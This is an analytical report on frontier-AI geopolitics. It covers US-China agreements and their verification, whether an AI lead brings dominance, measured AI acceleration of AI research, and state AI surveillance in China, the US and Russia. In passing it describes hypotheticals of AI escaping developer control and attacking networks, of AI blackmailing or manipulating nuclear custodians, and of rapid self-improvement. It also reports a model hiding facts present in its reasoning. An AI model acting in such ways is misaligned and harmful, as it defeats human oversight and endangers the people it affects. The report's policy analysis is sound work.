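Countries that cannot build frontier AI still supply much of what is needed to build it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korea makes most of the specialised memory used with them, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. If these countries acted together, they could make their cooperation conditional on safety rules that applied to both American and Chinese developers.

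Neutral countries could also do jobs that neither superpower would trust the other to do, such as hosting the American chips that Patell and Guest would put on deposit, holding one of the keys to a joint system, or providing inspectors. Any agreement on chips would need help from the countries the chips pass through. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a Singapore facility that buys chips under a valid licence and secretly sends them on to China.

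The main obstacle is that most of these suppliers depend on the United States for their defence. Taiwan is in no position to cut off the country it hopes will protect it from China. So far the suppliers' leverage has mostly served American export controls. Hosting deposited chips could also make a small country a target in a war between its larger neighbours.

The influence of supplier countries may also fade. If AI becomes able to design chips and run factories, the leading power will need foreign suppliers less. Countries that want a say in how others use frontier AI therefore have a reason to ask for it soon.

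### Agreed limits or a joint halt

The United States and China could also agree to limit AI development without sharing any of it. They might cap the compute used in a training run, ban fully autonomous AI research, or stop training more capable models. Amodei's pacing plan ends with a limited agreement of this kind, while Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible.

At best, a joint limit would let both countries avoid a risk that each would accept only out of fear of the other. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI. A joint limit would give safety researchers more time without changing which country was ahead.

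But they do not think a voluntary halt would work. The abilities that would trigger one, such as skill at hacking, are exactly what armed forces want. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and without a way to check, both would continue. A government therefore has to know what inspectors could find:

| What inspectors would check | How they could check it | What they could miss |
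| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Licences that record every sale and move, and chips that report which country they are in | Chips that smugglers have already moved, and older chips without these features |
| Data centres | Satellite images, visits, and cameras that show signs of tampering | Smaller sites, and forbidden work in a permitted data centre |
| Training runs | Chips that need regular authorisation, connect only to approved chips, or can run models but not train them | Training on uncontrolled chips, and research into more efficient methods |
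| Models | Tests of each declared model, and AI inspectors that report only whether it follows the rules | Secret models, and changes made after the test |

Governments could introduce some controls on chips fairly soon. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a chip can calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres from the time signals take to reach it from known places. That is enough to show whether it has left the country. Chips such as Nvidia's H100 already have security features that software updates could adapt for this purpose. Patell and Guest note that more ambitious controls built into the hardware might need several years of development.

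Current records of AI chips are poor. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by enough to build thirteen machines of 100,000 chips each. If an agreement began with such uncertain figures, a state could run a large secret project, at least until those chips wore out.

Inspectors would find it even harder to prove that a state has no dangerous AI, because they would have to show that every declared model is safe and that there are no undeclared ones. Even a careful test of a declared model can soon be out of date, because its owner can retrain it. Developers would also not want to show inspectors much, because the inspectors might learn how to build better models. AI inspectors that erased everything except their verdict could help, but nobody has yet shown that two rival powers would trust the same one.

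Better algorithms would weaken any limit on compute over time. Suppose the compute needed to train an equally capable model halves each year. A limit of 100 units would have to fall to 50 after one year and 12.5 after three to keep capabilities from rising. Eventually, a dangerous training run might fit in a data centre small enough to hide. Limits on compute could therefore delay dangerous AI for several years, but probably not forever.

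In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, even imperfect verification is worth having if it makes each side confident enough to hold back. A government that expects to gain a lot from cheating, or to suffer badly if the other side cheats, would want stronger evidence.

A limit on very large new training runs is probably the most realistic place to start, because these runs need many chips in a few places. Autonomous AI research worries Amodei and Hendrycks most, but a ban on it would be far harder to check, because companies could do the research in data centres they already have.

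### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government then published its own account of the results. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published by China's state news agency, Xinhua, lists two steps on AI. The countries agreed to set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

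The American account, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is nearly the same as the Chinese one. ChinaTechNews.com quoted both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House expected the next exchange "by November" and called AI "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general. It said China had agreed to use this term too, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout.

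The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an American AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese computers. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. A channel also lets a government report an incident without giving anyone the right to inspect its laboratories.

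These were announcements, and Xinhua's list does not mention a signed document on AI. According to the list, the two armed forces had only agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

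Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control. The report does not mention the new dialogue, the incident channel or any agreement on military AI.

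The claim of a military agreement comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He then described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That rule would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets in a small operation. A week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

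Even a signed version would be difficult to verify. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is involved in the decision, but an outside inspector could not easily tell whether the officer had considered any of them. The agreement as Bessent described it is still slightly broader than the one Xi reached with President Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement limits how capable a country's AI may become.

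Trump remained opposed to global rules, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the meeting, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

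Trump's position makes a world agency very unlikely while he is president. A narrower deal with Beijing is still possible, since he has already accepted an incident channel and, if Bessent is right, a rule on military decisions. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

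## Would leading in AI let one state dominate the others?

Each of these positions depends on how much power a lead in AI would bring. Anthropic's wish for a large lead and Katzke and Futerman's fear of a preventive attack both rest on the assumption that a lead would bring a great deal of power. If a lead turned out to be small or brief, who held it would matter less, and there would be less to gain from racing.

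In the earlier example, country A had a 20% chance of abusing decisive power and country B a 40% chance. If leading in AI had only a 10% chance of bringing such power, the risk would be 2% with A ahead and 4% with B ahead. The difference between them would then be two percentage points instead of twenty, and a race that carried a 5% chance of war would not be worth running. Both risks would still exceed the 1% limit, so there would be a case for restraining whoever leads even if dominance is unlikely.

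### From a better model to power over other states

Hacking is the quickest route because it needs no factories. A state whose model finds an unknown flaw could use it the same week, if it can reach the target's network, but the target can repair its software, disconnect vital systems and keep backups. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that an attack on a country's military communications would probably disable them only for a while, so the attacker would have to follow up with force. If both sides could break into each other's systems, neither could be sure its own weapons would work, which might make both more cautious. It would be far more dangerous if only one side could do it.

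A new weapon design takes time to put into use. Fearon notes that even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm still needs factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions about how to use it. Meanwhile, a rival can steal the design or look for a cheap defence, such as decoys.

Amodei uses drones as his example of how China might dominate democracies. Drones have already helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold off Russia. Fearon guesses that AI would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross open ground. Bauschard adds that supplying drones means finding minerals, making parts, powering factories and moving the finished drones to the war. China is strong in manufacturing, so it might turn a small lead in models into a large lead in drones more easily than the United States could.

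AI could also speed up research in general, for example on new materials or medicines. Laboratories would still have to run physical experiments, some of which take months however clever the researcher is. Other countries could learn from the results by reading papers, buying products or spying.

Faster economic growth would be an even slower route to dominance. If AI raised one country's growth to 30% a year while its rival grew at 3%, the first economy would double in size relative to the second in about three years. Such growth would be extraordinary, and the rival would have warning. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists physical and financial limits on such a boom, including the supply of chip factories, electricity, and skilled electricians, and investors' ability to finance up to $9 trillion of spending in five years.

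The last route, AI that speeds up AI development, matters most because better AI would speed up all the others. It needs a lot of compute for experiments, but most of the work happens inside data centres, so factories and armies don't slow it down. A rival could respond by stealing the model's weights, distilling its outputs or, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, sabotaging the project.

### Why a lead may not last

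Bauschard agrees that the United States should keep up with China, but he thinks people who warn about a Chinese lead don't explain how a better model would lead to military domination. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals. He would ask whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether it can beat the other side's countermeasures, and whether it will outlast the next model release. A Chinese system that could break into American weapons without the Americans detecting or stopping it would be a serious advantage. A higher place in a ranking might mean very little, as Kimi K3's quick fall in the Artificial Analysis ranking suggests.

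In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5 existed, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued more broadly that most technologies don't give the leading country a lasting advantage. Edison got rich from electricity, but every developed country now has it, along with cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where America's rivals had somewhat worse planes. A country two years behind would still have AI, though not as good.

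Britain's industrial lead over China is a less comforting precedent. It helped Britain win the Opium War of 1839 to 1842 and force open Chinese ports, although Britain had no single decisive weapon. But that lead had taken decades to build, and China was far from catching up.

Alexander made an exception for a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming almost overnight. He doubted this would happen, partly because compute is often the limiting resource. Like Katzke and Futerman, he thought that anyone who expects it should worry first about losing control. People who think AI is an ordinary technology, on the other hand, have little reason to race.

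Alexander also argued that after a takeoff it would hardly matter whether Xi Jinping or an American was in charge, because a ruler nobody could overthrow would have no reason to put people in camps. This is much less convincing, because rulers have persecuted people for their beliefs as well as out of fear of revolt. Pettit would also object to a ruler nobody could overthrow, even a kind one.

Bauschard accuses Amodei of being similarly inconsistent in warning that AI may escape human control but assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing. The accusation isn't quite fair, since Amodei's warning about Chinese projects also covers loss of control.

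There are also many possibilities between AI as an ordinary technology and an overnight takeoff. If AI research ran several times faster for a year or two, developers might keep control of it and still gain a very large lead.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Between August and October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated whether this had begun at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

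METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

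The estimate has some weaknesses. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, Lorica notes, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check that evidence.

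Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

1. AI improves through more compute and through better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
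2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, output rises with the square root of each, so two to three times the output from the same compute takes four to nine times the work.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the figure to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra warns that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same reasoning shows that acceleration faces strong limits, because doubling the pace again would take more than another fourfold increase in researchers' output, unless compute for experiments also grew faster. It also suggests that America's advantage in compute would become more valuable as AI took over the researchers' work.

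OpenAI's data show a sharper change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, use the company's figures for 13 models to show that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, before developers train it further to be useful.

AI may not be the main cause of the drop. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, much of the drop was a one-off. This explanation fits OpenAI's public statements about its spring model, and nobody outside the company can rule it out.

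OpenAI's research agents are still uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set the company's research priorities, and that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as measures such as the amount of code written. Similarly, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals.

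AI is probably speeding up AI research already, perhaps by a lot. The effect on a lead depends on whether the follower speeds up too. Suppose China is six months behind the leader and research in both countries doubles in pace. China stays six months behind, but those six months now contain a year's worth of progress at the old speed. At eight times the old speed, they would contain four years' worth. The leader would have a much larger advantage, but still only six months to use it before China reached the same point, which is enough time for a hacking campaign but far too little time to rebuild an army.

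If American research doubled in pace and Chinese research did not, a six-month gap would grow within a year to eighteen months of progress at the old pace. This case should worry Beijing most. Segal thinks self-improving AI could also leave countries such as India and Japan permanently behind. The gap between the United States and China doesn't seem to have widened this way yet. By October 2026, Anthropic's progress had been faster for about a year, but DeepSeek's researchers still estimated that China was three to six months behind.

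### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, and it let the United States bring most of its soldiers home while still deterring a Soviet attack on Western Europe.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not let Washington dictate to Moscow. The Soviet Union tightened its grip on Eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but it was an airlift of food and coal that defeated the blockade. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested its own bomb. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date.

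The United States did not dominate the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because it had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. Truman also did not want to start such a war, although some Americans argued for one. A more aggressive government might have gained more from the same monopoly, so even then it mattered which government held it.

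A lead in AI could be more useful than a lead in nuclear weapons was. Unlike a bomb, AI can help build its successor. A developer can also copy a trained model as often as its compute allows, whereas each bomb took scarce uranium or plutonium. A state could use AI for small, deniable attacks, which a president would order far more readily than the destruction of a city. On the other hand, Stalin had no nuclear weapons to deter the United States until 1949, while China now has several hundred warheads.

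### Would nuclear weapons still deter a state with far better AI?

To escape retaliation, the leading state would have to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop every one the rival launched. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

A first strike has to work almost perfectly. Suppose the rival has 200 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying them all is 13%. With a 99.9% chance per launcher, that rises to 82%, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that at least one launcher survives. The attacker could not rehearse the operation, so it would have to rely on a simulation and could lose its cities if the simulation was wrong.

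The rival would also adapt. It could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or keep missile submarines in lakes, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Even perfect missile defences might not help, since the rival could smuggle a warhead across the border in advance. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

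Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker. North Korea's economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion, and the United States, with a far larger arsenal, has not persuaded it to give them up.

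This is the best reason to doubt that AI would let one state rule the world, but it isn't conclusive. Cutting a system off from outside networks helps less than it seems to. Iran's centrifuge plant was not connected to the internet, and Stuxnet still got in. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could blackmail or manipulate the people in charge of the weapons. Adapting also takes years, which a country might not have if its rival's AI improved very suddenly. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that the country's leaders might attack out of fear, even if the fear was mistaken.

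Nuclear weapons also protect only some countries, and only from some threats. Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state seize territory its opponent would not risk nuclear war over. For example, he says improved targeting might matter in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. A country with far better AI probably could not conquer China, Russia or the United States, but it might be able to dominate Brazil or Indonesia unless a nuclear power protected them.

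### What would show which side is right

Several developments would help settle the question, some of them within a year:

| What to watch | If a lead can become decisive | If the sceptics are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace of progress inside leading laboratories | It keeps rising well past double | It levels off as ideas get harder to find and compute runs short |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | It keeps falling at the 2026 rate | It returns to something like the earlier rate |
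| China's lag | It grows as American research becomes more automated | It stays at a few months |
| Research agents | They choose good research questions themselves | They still depend on people for this |
| Time from a new model to a working weapon | Weeks or months | Years |
| Disputes between nuclear powers | The side with weaker AI gives way on vital interests | It holds out and adapts its forces |

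China's lag is the most useful of these because outsiders can measure it and it bears directly on whether a rival can keep up. It should be measured in capability as well as months, since a steady six-month lag is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

Better data from inside the companies would help too. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, partly so that developers could compare their progress and agree on safety standards. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But pretraining loss doesn't measure progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make rapid gains there that its loss curve wouldn't show.

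## How governments use AI on their own populations

Nuclear weapons may protect a state from a rival with better AI, but they don't protect people from their own government. How a government treats its people now is some of the best evidence of what it would do with more capable systems. Most of this evidence concerns older AI, such as facial recognition and software that searches police databases. It shows what governments want from AI and what restrains them, but it probably understates what they could do with frontier models, which could read every message a person has ever sent.

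### Surveillance and detention in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official files and gives officers lists of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch found that the platform flagged Uyghurs for legal, everyday things such as travel and personal relationships, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s big data policing platform ‘arbitrarily’ targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*.

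According to the China Cables, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials detained 706 of them as criminal suspects and sent another 15,683, almost two-thirds of the total, to what China calls vocational training centres, which they could do without a court's permission.

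Many of the people in those camps have since moved to prisons or forced labour, according to research by the historian Rian Thum described in Radio Free Asia's *China has half a million Uyghurs in prison or detention* (2025). The Financial Times' *How China is breaking apart a people and its culture* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities prosecuted more than 578,000 people in Xinjiang between 2017 and 2022. The Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, compiled that figure from official data and estimates that one Uyghur in 26 is in prison. That would be roughly 450,000 of the region's about 11.6 million Uyghurs, close to Thum's figure of half a million. Some of these prisoners committed ordinary crimes, and nobody knows how many are in prison because software flagged them.

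The UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects this and describes its policy as counter-terrorism. In February 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, complained about the lack of follow-up on his office's recommendations (AFP, *UN rights chief slams China’s failure to improve Uyghur rights*, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) found in August that mass arbitrary detention and surveillance were continuing.

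Anthropic argues that surveillance technology made repression in Xinjiang possible on a scale that humans alone could not have achieved. That is probably true of the surveillance itself, but the rest of the repression took an enormous number of people. The authorities advertised about 100,000 security jobs in a year and sent more than a million officials to stay in the homes of Uyghur and other Muslim families. Xinjiang is therefore a poor example of repression without helpers, because it shows that a government can find them when it wants to.

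Chinese law barely restrains any of this. Counter-terrorism and "de-extremification" rules define extremism so broadly that police can treat wearing a beard or a veil as extremist. Courts answer to the Communist Party and convict more than 99.9% of criminal defendants. In practice, only the Party's leaders could end the programme.

### Unrest and facial recognition

Xinjiang might be an exception, since Beijing treats the region as a security emergency. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) covers all of China and tests whether unrest leads local governments to buy facial recognition, and whether the technology then reduces unrest.

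Researchers matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog. After an area had unrest, its authorities bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to show that the cameras reduced unrest, because a government might buy them just as protests were dying down anyway. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how much people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. In areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

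Companies that won such contracts also benefited, producing about 50% more software products in the two years afterwards, including products for commercial customers. MIT News describes a cycle in which the state's demand for control helps the AI industry, whose products help the state keep control.

The study takes its record of unrest from the news, a weakness that is hard to fix. If the authorities who buy cameras also suppress reporting, the cameras will look more effective than they are. Even so, the study is the best evidence that AI already helps an authoritarian government stay in power, and it undermines the hope that repression must hold back a country's technology.

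### Political censorship of models

China also controls the content AI systems can generate. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch.

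A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 sets tests for how AI models answer questions and which ones they refuse. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those tested. Another 500 questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. A model therefore can't pass by avoiding politics and has to give acceptable answers.

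*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) found that DeepSeek's model often included sensitive facts in its written reasoning and then omitted or rephrased them in its answer. Its training led it to withhold information it had. Because the weights are public, people abroad can remove some of this censorship. In 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to remove it. Most people in China use the official app, where they can't remove the censorship.

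The American government has also tried to influence the politics of models, but with much weaker tools. A July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A company that ignores the order can lose government customers but can still sell its model to everyone else.

### Immigration enforcement and surveillance in the United States

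American agencies use AI most aggressively on immigrants. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the data company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps staff choose whom to deport and track each case. That year the State Department began using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas.

ICE officers also use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer photographs someone in the street, and the app searches government databases for the face. The news site 404 Media reported that the app can search about 200 million images, that people cannot refuse a scan, and that the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens. Illinois and Chicago, which sued over the practice in January 2026, say officers have made more than 100,000 scans. According to Bennie Thompson, a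 senior Democrat in Congress, ICE told lawmakers that officers are allowed to trust a match over a birth certificate.

That would be a serious mistake even if the app were very accurate. If the chance that photographs of two different people match were only one in a billion, searching 200 million images for someone who is not in the database would still produce a false match about 18% of the time. ICE has not published the app's real error rate.

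ICE was holding about 70,000 people in January 2026. That is one in 5,000 US residents, compared with one in 26 Uyghurs. Most immigration detainees have at least some access to a judge. The share of arrests that depended on AI is unknown in both the US and Xinjiang.

The US Constitution limits searches, but no federal law specifically covers police use of facial recognition. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Agencies responded in part by buying similar data from commercial brokers, which requires no warrant. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop these purchases, but the Senate did not.

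Frontier AI makes that gap more dangerous because a model could go through everyone's records, while analysts only had time to study a few people's. One AI company therefore tried to prevent its model from being used for this work.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gives the public, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, demanded that the company drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

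Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out both sides' reasons in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Defense Department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, a department official, recalled Anthropic suggesting that the department could phone the company in real time to ask for an exception, which no commander would want to do in a battle.

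The department also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who sets the limits. The government's best argument is that elected leaders and the law, rather than a company's executives, should limit what the armed forces do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vital supplier controlling lawful military uses. Anthropic's best argument is that a "lawful use" standard protects people very little when the law is out of date.

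On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

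Hegseth made the designation formal in March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Lin blocked the measures within weeks and ruled finally in August. The other case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains how the two courts could reach opposite results:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
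| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a supply-chain risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic's control over how it trains Claude is a risk, whatever its motives |
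| Effect | Blocks the ban across the government and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic | Keeps Claude out of the department's systems and defence work |

Lin found the government's evidence weak. The government justified the designation with a four-page memo, mostly about the risk that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic could do neither after delivering a model, and the government later dropped that argument. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also stressed that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

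The appeals court considered future versions of Claude, which the department will need and whose behavior Anthropic will decide. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law for deception and sabotage. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

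Under the majority's reading, a supplier's good motives are irrelevant, so a future defence secretary could argue that a model trained to refuse to help with a coup is also a security risk. The appeals court did not rule on such training.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Department of War can exclude Claude, while other agencies can use it.

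Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not have enforced its own ban on such surveillance, because it cannot see how the department uses Claude. Its refusal kept Claude out of some government work, and a competitor took its place. The company estimates the cost to be in the billions of dollars.

### Russia

Moscow has more than 200,000 surveillance cameras, many of them linked to facial recognition, and police have used them to find protesters and men avoiding the draft. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online. By his account, they used facial recognition to identify him and then to catch him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for demonstrating without notifying the authorities.

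Glukhin lost his appeal in Russia and went to the European Court of Human Rights. In July 2023 the court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. By then Russia had left the European human rights system and passed a law against carrying out the court's new rulings, so the judgment had no effect there.

### Do institutions make the difference?

Amodei and others who trust the United States more than China with the most capable AI systems base much of their case on courts, elections and a free press. If they are right, there should be cases where these institutions stopped a government from doing something it wanted.

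An important case of a government monitoring its own population predates modern AI. After 2001, the US National Security Agency secretly collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave the evidence to journalists in 2013. An appeals court ruled the programme illegal in May 2015, and Congress ended it that year, after it had run for more than a decade.

Other cases were quicker. In 2022 the US tax agency dropped a plan to make people scan their faces to use its website, after weeks of criticism from both parties. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the administration's policy of deporting foreign students and academics for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment, though the ruling did not ban the software used to search for such speech. Elections can also end such programs, as in 2010, when Britain's new government scrapped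 its predecessor's identity card scheme and destroyed the national register behind it.

Of the checks on government use of AI, companies' refusal to sell has the weakest record. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, but Clearview AI kept selling, and ICE became one of its customers. Similarly, OpenAI signed with the Pentagon after another company had refused its terms. Refusal works only if every capable supplier also refuses or the law supports it.

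China also limits some surveillance, but no Chinese court has stopped a surveillance programme that the national leadership wanted. In 2021 a court in Hangzhou ordered a business, a wildlife park, to delete a visitor's facial data. The following year officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 people red, which restricted their movements, to keep them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. After a public outcry, the authorities punished five local officials, who had embarrassed the government.

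| | China | United States | Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main uses | Policing in Xinjiang, preventing protest, censoring models | Immigration enforcement, analysis of purchased data | Finding protesters and draft evaders |
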